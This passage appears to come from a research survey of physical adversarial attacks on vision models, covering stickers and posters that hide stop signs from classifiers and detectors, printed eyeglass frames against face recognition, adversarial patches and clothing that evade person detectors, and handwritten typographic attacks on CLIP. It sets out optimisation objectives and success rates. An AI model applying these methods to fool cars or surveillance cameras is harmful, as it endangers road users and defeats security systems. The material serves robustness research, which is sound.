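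In the laboratory, the team photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car approaching the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The success rates below include only images that the classifier gave the wrong label the team had chosen.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory photographs | Drive-by frames |
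|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with faint changes | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that spell words, like graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white sticker blocks | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white sticker blocks | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier labelled a clean sign correctly in every frame. When the sign had the sticker blocks on it, the classifier sometimes favoured one label only narrowly. For example, from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

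The well-known figure of 84.8% depends on the team having cropped every frame by hand to match the neatly framed signs used in the optimisation. A car would have to do this cropping itself. The team later retested the sticker blocks with partly random crops that kept most of the sign in view. The classifier for US signs then gave the attacker's intended label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For the German classifier, the rates were 60% and 100%. Less careful cropping made the attacker's choice of label less reliable, but the classifiers still rarely classified the sign correctly.

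Schneier on Security's blog post *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (August 2017) said that the researchers could confuse "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars", but their experiment involved no detection algorithm or self-driving car.

### The October reply

Lu and colleagues, who in July had doubted that such attacks would work on approaching cars, answered in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they found altered signs about as often as unaltered ones. The group then obtained the full-resolution videos from Eykholt and colleagues and got much the same result, with Faster R-CNN finding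 even small and distant signs. Lu and colleagues said the effect was so strong that there was no point in testing its statistical significance.

They offered four reasons, all of which concern the hand-made crop as a stand-in for a detector.

Cropping a sign along its edges and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A sign photographed at 40 feet then looks nearly the same as one photographed at 10 feet, but with less detail. A claim that the stickers work at every distance therefore means much less when the signs are cropped first.

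A detector also places its boxes imprecisely. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.5. A box of the right size can be off sideways by a third of its width and still pass, because the shared area is then 2/3 of a box and the combined area 4/3. The sticker pattern therefore appears in many positions in the input to the detector's classification step, and Lu and colleagues speculated that this would disrupt the pattern.

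Their third reason was resolution. The two sign classifiers used images of 32 × 32 pixels, so an attacker needs to change relatively few pixels. The version of YOLO they described divides an image of 448 × 448 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid, so each prediction draws on at least 64 × 64 pixels. Finally, a detector uses context. YOLO computes its predictions from much of the image, including parts of the street that the attacker has not touched.

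These are sensible reasons, but the experiment did not separate their effects. It was also a test of transfer, because Eykholt and colleagues had optimised their stickers against small classifiers. It is not very surprising that the stickers had no effect on two large detectors with a different structure. The experiment could not show what would happen if somebody optimised a sign against a detector from the start.

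Lu and colleagues also had a more theoretical objection. Classifiers label most ordinary pictures correctly, so mislabelled pictures must be rare. A sign that stays adversarial across two viewing angles and a range of distances needs a continuous set of mislabelled pictures, arranged in the same way as the views of a real object. They doubted that a network's errors would line up like this, and thought it more likely that cropping had removed the differences between the views. But the errors don't have to line up for a typical pattern, because the attacker's optimisation searches an enormous number of patterns for one where they do. The 3D-printed turtle is an example that cropping cannot explain, since cropping does not remove the differences between the sides of a solid object.

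The paper claimed only that there was no evidence yet that anyone could build a physical adversarial example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were "necessarily immune". It predicted that a pattern that fooled a detector occasionally, under the right circumstances, was more likely to exist than one that did so reliably, and would be less of a nuisance.

### Three printed signs

Two months later Lu, Sibai and Fabry supplied some of the missing evidence themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the eight corners of the sign in every frame by hand, which let them paste any design 𝒯 onto the sign with the correct slant, size and brightness. Then they searched for a design that minimised

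$$\frac{s_1(\mathcal{T}) + s_2(\mathcal{T}) + \dots + s_N(\mathcal{T})}{N}$$

To get s_i, they pasted the design into frame i, collected all the boxes that Faster R-CNN proposed for a stop sign, and took the highest stop-sign score among them. The objective is the average of these scores over the N training frames. Each step changed every colour value by the smallest amount an image file can record. The search took hundreds or thousands of steps, and larger steps stalled it.

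A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in a single frame, but a design that worked across frames needed drastic changes. A penalty for visible change altered the pattern without making it faint. The group printed three designs, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. The table gives the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign.

| Design | Pasted into video frames | Printed and filmed | Clean sign nearby |
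|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no penalty for visible change | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2: with penalty | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3: with penalty, many more steps | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three designs work almost perfectly as digital edits. Printed, the first two do little better than no attack at all, and only the third, which has by far the most extreme pattern, clearly lowers detection. (The clean sign was 20 inches across and the altered ones 30. Small signs are harder to find, so the comparison probably understates what the patterns did.)

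Even in the third result, the detector may have missed the sign because of poor contrast with the tree behind it, as a caption in the paper acknowledges. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the third sign in 13 of 77 frames and the clean one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the third sign in 65 of 132 frames and the clean one in 80 of 128, and when the car was near, it found the third sign in 48 of 51. The pattern did have an effect, since the clean sign was easy to find against the same trees, but most of its success came against trees. The group had forecast something close to this in October.

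The designs partly transferred to YOLO. It detected the third sign in about half the frames, but without counts for a clean sign it is hard to say how much the pattern affected detection. The group also tried to confine the changes to a small region, as with stickers, and mostly failed. They concluded that the box-prediction step acts as "a form of natural defense", and speculated that better simulation of viewing conditions might narrow the gap between digital and physical results.

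Large patterns were stronger in one respect, their resistance to a loss of resolution. Halving a picture's resolution and enlarging it again restored detection in all ten single-frame attacks. It helped very little against designs made for many frames, where it raised the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the first sign from 1 to 8 out of 110.

### Attacks designed for detectors

In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, reported that two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign hid it from YOLO v2 until the camera was close. The note did not give the algorithm. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) gave the full account and explained why stickers could work after all.

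YOLO v2 divides the picture into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 boxes in total. To make a sign disappear, an attacker has to keep the stop-sign probability below the detection threshold in every one. The team therefore replaced the classifier's loss with the highest of all these probabilities. If p with the indices s and b is the stop-sign probability in box b of cell s, the new loss is

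$$\max\{\,p_{1,1},\; p_{1,2},\; \dots,\; p_{361,5}\,\}$$

If the largest value is below the threshold, all the others are too. The team's first attempts still failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the picture, as one would expect from Lu and colleagues' reasoning about position. The team fixed this by placing the sign at a random position and rotation in each round of the optimisation. They also changed the penalty to target differences between neighbouring pixels, because smooth, blotchy patterns remain visible from further away than pixelated ones.

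The researchers started filming 30 feet from the sign, stopped when it left the camera's view, and counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They had optimised the attack against YOLO v2 only and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attack transfers to a detector it was not optimised against.

| Detector and place | Poster over the sign | Two stickers |
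|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The poster's success rate was 13 percentage points lower outdoors than indoors on the detector it was made for, and 46 points lower on the other one. The stickers did badly when the sign was partly out of the picture, probably because a sticker was also out of view. The team also reported that the attack failed when poor light, distance or sharp angles hid the pattern's fine detail and left only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible. In a preliminary test of the opposite attack, stickers on a wall or cupboard made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

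Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly. This detector works in two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain something, and the second classifies each region. Several overlapping regions usually cover the same sign, so an attack that fools the classifier in one of them achieves nothing if another still returns "stop sign". Chen and colleagues combined EOT with an average over all the regions:

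$$\min_{z}\;\; \text{average over scenes of} \left(\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_m}{m}\right) \;+\; c\,\|z - x_o\|^2$$

Here z is the altered sign and x_o is the ordinary one. Each scene is a background with the altered sign placed in it under a simulated view. The detector proposes m regions for the scene, and L_i is the loss towards the target label in region i. The last term penalises distance from the ordinary sign. The detector discards redundant regions in a step that has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed gradients through the second stage alone. They left the white letters untouched so that people could still read the sign.

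The constant c sets how heavily a pattern is penalised for being visible. A conspicuous pattern with the target label "person" produced that label in 87% of 15 indoor photographs, while a fainter version, made with a larger c, produced it in 13%.

In the drive-by test, each conspicuous sign stood next to a real one in a car park, and a vehicle approached from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph. The detector found the real sign in every frame.

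| Target of the pattern | Frames | Labelled "stop sign" | Another label | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is the strongest result of the exchange, because the real sign stood in the same light and at the same distance. It also weakens the argument Lu and colleagues made the previous summer, when they expected a majority vote over a car's video frames to correct the error. Here the vote would have gone against the stop sign by hundreds of frames to one or none. The attacker had less control over which label replaced it, since the target label appeared in under half the frames.

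### What it costs to fool a detector

The statement that no evidence existed was out of date within two months. By mid-2018 it was no longer reasonable to argue that physical attacks could not work on detectors because detectors find their own bounding boxes. Attackers could include the shifting box among the conditions they averaged over. The objection is more accurate as a claim that detectors take more effort to attack.

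One drawback of these attacks is that they are easy to see. In October 2017 Lu and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples are interesting only because the changes seem to be very small, and against detectors they are not. Chen and colleagues call their own patterns overt and expect people to notice them but still read the sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that a perturbation must be large for the camera to pick it up, and that a large perturbation is very noticeable on a surface as plain as a traffic sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* calls even the earlier stickers used against classifiers "far from subtle".

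The distance to the sign is another factor. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, rebuilt the sticker attack on YOLO v2. With the original outdoor set-up, they measured a success rate of 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%. They then filmed the sign from the driving lane, because cars pass stop signs at the roadside rather than driving straight at them.

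| Distance | Clean sign found | Sign with stickers found |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The stickers made a real difference only in the last few metres. Wang and colleagues nevertheless give the attack an overall success rate of 71.2%, which equals the average share of missed frames over nine distance ranges. By the same arithmetic, a clean sign "succeeds" 66.4% of the time, because this detector finds no sign at all beyond 25 m. A success rate for a detector attack means little without the rate for an unaltered sign at the same distances, and the 2018 results for YOLO v2 were published without one. (Those videos began at 30 feet, about 9 m, where Wang and colleagues found clean signs in every frame, so the omission probably matters little there.)

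The main weakness of these attacks is that they transfer poorly to other models. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of each conspicuous sign. The detectors still found a stop sign in 102 of 105 cases with the pattern designed to cause any error, and in 60 of 105 with the "person" pattern, which fooled three of the seven most of the time. Wang and colleagues tested a printed sign that another team had made to fool Faster R-CNN. The copy of Faster R-CNN that Wang's team had trained separately found the sign in every frame up to 40 m. An attack may therefore fail if the attacker doesn't know which model a car uses, or has the right type of model with different weights.

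More recent attacks also work less well in poor light. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports success rates for an altered stop sign of 85.4% on sunny days, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, with the worst night results at longer distances. There is also some reason to discount figures from simulation. Hingun (2022), in *REAP*, pasted adversarial patches onto more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs, matching pose and lighting, and found that success in simpler simulations did not predict success under these conditions. REAP is also a digital test, so it is better evidence of a gap between crude and careful simulation than of any particular success rate on the road.

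ShapeShifter still works on some detectors eight years later. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a vehicle approached a printed ShapeShifter sign from 50 m. The sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 m and 20 m. A second model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the stop sign at both distances, and the vehicle's software used the disagreement between the two models to flag an attack. The attacker had optimised the sign against the detector alone, so the test doesn't show how well the check would work against a sign designed to fool both models.

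## Visible patches and worn items

The patterns that hid stop signs from detectors were large and obvious, whereas most research on adversarial examples had required perturbations to be too small for a person to notice. Researchers had not based this requirement on studies of attackers.

### Where the small-perturbation rule came from

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues traced the rule that changes must be imperceptible back to an early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues that was unrelated to security. A network labelled a picture correctly, then mislabelled a copy that people could not tell from the original. The result was surprising because the change was invisible, and it suggested that networks do not see as people do.

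Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then used a toy problem in which an image could be changed only up to a numerical limit. It was easy to score because a barely changed image keeps its correct label, so nobody has to check it again. They hoped that solutions to the toy problem would work on other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this did not seem to have happened by 2018, but well over fifty papers had studied defences under roughly the same rules, and many cited security as their reason.

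Gilmer and colleagues asked what limits real attackers face.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original | No compelling case found |
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter, to viewers who will put up with odd cropping |
| The input must not look suspicious | A banned person walking past cameras and guards with their face uncovered |
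| The input must carry a message or do a job | Spam and malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A subtle change can help an attacker because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if a subtle change fails, the attacker can try an obvious one.

They also showed that a defence against small changes may give little protection. They took the best defence then known for MNIST digits, which nobody had broken within its cap of 0.3 per pixel, and altered only the background pixels, without limit. The digits stayed readable, but the defended network failed on all of them. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts. An attacker could also submit unaltered pictures until the model made a mistake, and many defences made this easier because they lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

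The team did not find a compelling case, but one may still exist, and they called their own examples sketches. Goodfellow, a member of the team, still thought that studying small perturbations was useful basic research into how networks fail. But anyone who claims that a defence against small perturbations improves security needs to identify an attacker who is limited to them, and the papers the team surveyed rarely discussed such an attacker at any length.

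### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) had already chosen a looser limit in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They wanted to fool face recognition, in which a network names the person in a photograph, with inconspicuous disguises that a bystander could see but should not find odd.

They first tried invisible changes on digital photographs. Altering the whole face fooled the network every time, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But when they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as large. A pattern that faint would be lost in the printing, and nobody could apply it accurately to their skin anyway. The team therefore changed only the colours of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. To impersonate a chosen person, they solved

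$$\underset{r}{\arg\min}\;\left(\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}\big(f(x+r),\, c_t\big)\right) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here r is the colouring of the frames, X is a set of photographs of the wearer, f is the network and c_t is the person to impersonate. Summing over many photographs favours a colouring that still works when the wearer's pose or expression changes slightly. At each step, the program also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, a small-scale version of the averaging that EOT later generalised. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms.

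NPS is the non-printability score that Eykholt and colleagues later borrowed for their stop signs. TV, or total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

If a pixel differs from the one below it by 0.3 and from the one beside it by 0.4, it adds √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 to the total. Differences of 0.03 and 0.04 add only 0.05. Minimising the total produces soft blotches of colour instead of speckle.

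An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition, which the team called dodging, doesn't need to be mistaken for a particular person. The program raises the loss for the wearer's own name, and the attack succeeds if the system returns any other name.

Three members of the team wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. They tested the frames on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Each wearer tried to impersonate one randomly chosen person on each network. The last column counts only the photographs in which the network's confidence in the target passed a threshold that a careful operator might set (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger).

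| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 10 | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone. How well impersonation worked depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target, and six pairings are too few to estimate how often it would work in general.

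Wearer C evaded recognition 80% of the time, but only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. When he wore the standard frames, the smaller network recognised him in every photograph. The team suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him because he was the only person in its training set who wore them. A backdoor attacker creates this kind of association on purpose.

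*Accessorize to a Crime* came out on 24 October 2016, about nine months before Lu and colleagues objected that physical tests had ignored distance and angle. It showed that printed eyeglass frames could make a network give a specific wrong answer through a camera. The objection applies to its tests too. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Software also aligned each face to a standard position before the network processed it, which removes much of the variation, as hand-cropping did for the stop signs. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that a street camera would be harder to fool, and they did not test whether people would find the frames inconspicuous, leaving that to later work.

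Gilmer and colleagues also doubted the impersonation scenario because, if a guard stands at the checkpoint, the attacker would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the camera. They found it more plausible that a banned person would try to avoid recognition, which is also what the frames did best.

### One patch for any scene

Each pair of frames worked for one wearer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a pattern that an attacker could print and put down almost anywhere, without knowing what else would be in the picture. They gave up on subtlety altogether. The objective is

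$$\hat{p} = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\left[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\right]$$

The function A takes the patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result into image x at location l. The target label is ŷ. The averaging is the same as in EOT, except that the background and position also vary, so the patch cannot depend on any particular scene.

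Brown and colleagues thought adversarial patches work because of how people train image classifiers. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to label the photograph by whichever object stands out most. An optimised patch can stand out more than any real object.

"Adversarial Patch" (2017) describes a printed patch optimised to make five ImageNet classifiers output "toaster". One of the five labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests on 400 random images for each patch size, optimised patches produced the "toaster" label far more often than a picture of a real toaster did, even when one was tested on a classifier that had not been used to optimise it.

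The physical evidence is thin by comparison. The banana test demonstrated the patch on a network it was built to fool, but the team gave no success rate over many scenes. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app that the team had not optimised it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may have weakened it. Their claim that an attacker needn't know what type of classifier is in use therefore rests mainly on the digital tests.

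"Adversarial Patch" gives two reasons why an attack need not be hidden. Many systems run with nobody checking the inputs, and a person who notices a strange sticker may take it for art. A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern kept much of its effect in the digital tests.

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that made a detector miss every object in an image, wherever in the image the patch was. Some researchers had expected a detector to be less vulnerable, because it would label the patch "toaster" and still find everything else.

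### Carried boards and T-shirts

People are harder to hide than stop signs. They differ in clothing, build and posture, and they offer no fixed flat surface for a pattern. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, took this on with a printed board about 40 cm square, which a person holds in front of their body. They pasted candidate patches onto photographs of many different people and minimised

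$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The first two terms penalise unprintable colours and sharp contrasts, as with the eyeglass frames. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, where objectness is the detector's estimate that a box contains an object of any kind.

They also tried lowering the score for the label "person", alone or multiplied by objectness. This tended to push the detector towards a different label, and one patch ended up looking like a teddy bear. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv2 still found in a standard set of pedestrian photographs with the patches pasted in.

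| Patch | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product of the two scores | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

(The first figure is 100% by definition, because the team used the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the reference.)

Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it seemed to work "quite well", but gave no success rate. The person had to hold it in the right position, because the optimisation had always placed the patch at the centre of the body. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. The team predicted that a good simulation of clothing would make it possible to design a T-shirt print that makes the wearer virtually invisible to cameras using YOLO.

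Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, first tried the T-shirt without the simulation. They recreated the patch of Thys and colleagues with its published code, printed it on a shirt and filmed the wearer walking. It hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. A board stays flat, but a shirt creases and stretches with every step, and rotating or resizing a flat pattern does not imitate that. The team therefore measured how cloth moves:

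1. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it.
2. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame, up to 8 × 16 of them, and matched them between frames.
3. From the matched corners, they fitted a formula for how far every other point on the cloth had moved.
4. They applied these measured distortions to the candidate pattern during the optimisation, along with the usual changes of size, angle and light.

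The formula is a thin plate spline, a standard way of describing how a flexible sheet bends:

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\|\hat{p}_i - p\|), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

Δ is how far a point p, with coordinates φ and ψ, moves horizontally. A second copy of the formula gives its vertical movement. The terms with a₀, a₁ and a₂ shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly. Each c_i adds a bend that depends on p's distance from the matched corner p̂_i. If every c_i is zero, the cloth stays flat, the only case earlier methods could represent.

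A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found a companion in ordinary clothes. This check is useful because it excludes frames in which the detector was simply failing.

| Pattern on the shirt | Detector | Digital test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
| | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, no cloth model | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% |
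| | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth model | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the cloth raised the attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points in the physical tests. The best pattern's success rate was lower in physical tests than in digital ones, by 17 points on YOLOv2 and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Xu and colleagues describe the drop as around 10 points, which matches the indoor videos on YOLOv2 (64% success) but not the outdoor ones (47%).

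The shirt worked well only up to about 4 m away and 20 degrees off centre. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern turned out of view, and beyond 7 m the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The shirt hid a seated wearer in 32% of frames. Transfer was poor here too. Even in the digital tests, a pattern made for one of the two detectors fooled the other at most 13% of the time.

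### Whole outfits against defended detectors

A pattern that covers the whole body stays in view when the wearer turns. It also gives the attacker more surface to work with, which can defeat a defence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began by showing this with flat digital patches in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They used a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. It worked against patches of the usual size. But when the patches were 1.5 times as wide and optimised against the defence, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one.

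Few people would carry a board that big, so Zhang and colleagues made shirts and trousers. They optimised the fabric on a rendered 3D figure, seen from many sides, and did not try to make the clothes look natural. They also shifted the pattern slightly at each step to allow for different body shapes.

Two actors wore the clothes and turned in circles about 4 m from the camera. The target was Faster R-CNN, alone or with one of nine defences. The team made one outfit to fool the plain detector and another to fool three versions at once: plain, with adversarial training, and with the signal limit. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

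| Defence | Outfit made for the plain detector | Outfit made for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD, which looks for unusually dense detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS, which smooths sharp local contrasts | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| UDF, a protective pattern trained alongside attacks | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi, which paints over suspicious regions | 78.9% | 87.5% |
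| APE, which finds and limits unusual signals | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| FNC, the signal limit | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| SAC and NAPGuard, trained to find patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The two patch detectors gave the same results as no defence for every outfit tested, so they seem to have missed the clothes completely. They were trained to find a patch on a person, but here the pattern covered most of the person.

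Adversarial training did best, which complicates part of the argument against the small-perturbation rule. The model had trained on digital changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, too faint to see, yet this cut a garish outfit's success rate from 96.1% to 5.5%. However, an outfit made specifically for that model succeeded in 76.6% of frames, so the protection depended on the attacker not preparing for it.

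The physical sample is small, probably about 128 frames per figure, since all the published rates are multiples of 1/128. The defences worked best when the camera saw the wearer from the side, where less of the pattern shows. From the front, the three-version outfit beat every defence more than 80% of the time. When its wearer faced towards or away from the camera, the undefended detector missed them in 99.2% of frames on average across the distances tested. With LGS or UDF, the attack's success rate dropped noticeably beyond 6 m. Every physical test used some version of Faster R-CNN, so the results don't show how well the clothes would work against other detectors.

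Attacks on newer detectors also have high reported success rates, though some definitions of success are generous. *VFACamou* (2026), which tested printed textures outdoors, counts every frame in which the detector misses the person, including frames in which it would also have missed the person in ordinary clothes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothing made to fool YOLOv9 on images from a thermal camera, which records heat. It measured how often the detector missed people in ordinary clothes by having the same volunteers stand in the same positions in three kinds of clothes.

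| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Random pattern | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised pattern | 80.1% | 76.9% |

A random pattern already hid people about a quarter of the time, and optimising it added about 54 points both indoors and outdoors.

Old patterns do not necessarily work on new models. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, report an average success rate of 86.2% for camouflage clothing across detectors that included recent versions of YOLO. In one of their comparisons, the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues had a success rate of 12.6%. These figures appear to come from digital tests, with a rendered person pasted into street photographs, although the team also made and wore the clothes. They also restored a mild limit on how conspicuous the attack could be, building the pattern from small camouflage tiles so that it would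 look like something a person might wear. Sharif and colleagues had a similar aim for their glasses.

A success rate per frame also means something different for a surveillance camera than for a car, because a car may rely on the majority of its frames while an alarm may need only one detection. YOLOv2 still detected the wearer of Xu and colleagues' T-shirt in 43% of frames. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, argue that most earlier clothing fails over long videos because its designers optimised it one frame at a time. They instead optimised shirts, trousers and hats over whole walking sequences, and report that the printed garments worked reliably indoors and outdoors. Even at the 96.1% success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, the detector found the wearer in about one frame in 26, or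 roughly once every five seconds if a camera checks five frames a second.

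## Written instructions placed in a scene

Patches and patterned clothes are optimised against a particular detector and tend to fail on others. Models that link images with language can read words in a picture, so an attacker can influence their answers by placing text in the scene, without any optimisation.

### Words as evidence about an object

CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in early 2021, has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained the two parts together on images and text from the internet, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar lists. To classify a photograph, a user writes the possible labels and the model picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's.

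In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons, the units in the image half that each produce one number. Many responded to the same idea in different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider".

A simplified example shows why this causes errors. Suppose there are only two neurons, one for fruit and one for gadgets. The label "apple" then has the list (1, 0) and "iPod" has (0, 1). The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

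| Picture | Fruit neuron | Gadget neuron | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Apple with the word "iPod" on a piece of paper | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The fruit neuron has the same value in both rows. The written word adds more evidence for "iPod" than the apple provides for "apple".

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues put wrong handwritten labels on everyday objects and found that this often changed the classification. They called this a typographic attack. They regarded the handwritten labels as a proof of concept and measured success digitally, by pasting a word into the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made the model output "waste container" for 95.4% of the pictures, "shark" produced "great white shark"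 for 62.2%, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5%. The team had searched for words that worked well, so a randomly chosen word would probably do worse.

The attack works only on models that can read text, so it has a narrower range of targets than a patch. But it requires no gradients or access to the model, and OpenAI pointed out that it needs "no more technology than pen and paper". Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) have since built a dataset for tests on real handwriting. It matches photographs of physical typographic attacks with cleaned copies and digitally simulated versions, which helps to isolate the effect of the word.

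Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that these results make CLIP look sillier than it is. The model had to complete a caption with one label from a fixed list that did not include "an apple with a piece of paper on it", so it might have had the right information but no way to express it. A reader then pointed him to evidence that better-worded labels greatly reduce the errors, which Shah took as support for his view.

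Shah also described a test by Stanislav Fort, who added a handwritten sticker with the correct name to every picture in a standard set. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. An invisible pixel perturbation could then change the label despite the correct sticker, and a new sticker could change it back.

Better labels help when someone can write them in advance, but this is harder when the model generates its own answer and a machine acts on it.

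### From a label to an instruction

A vision-language model answers in sentences. In the notation of Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, it computes

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

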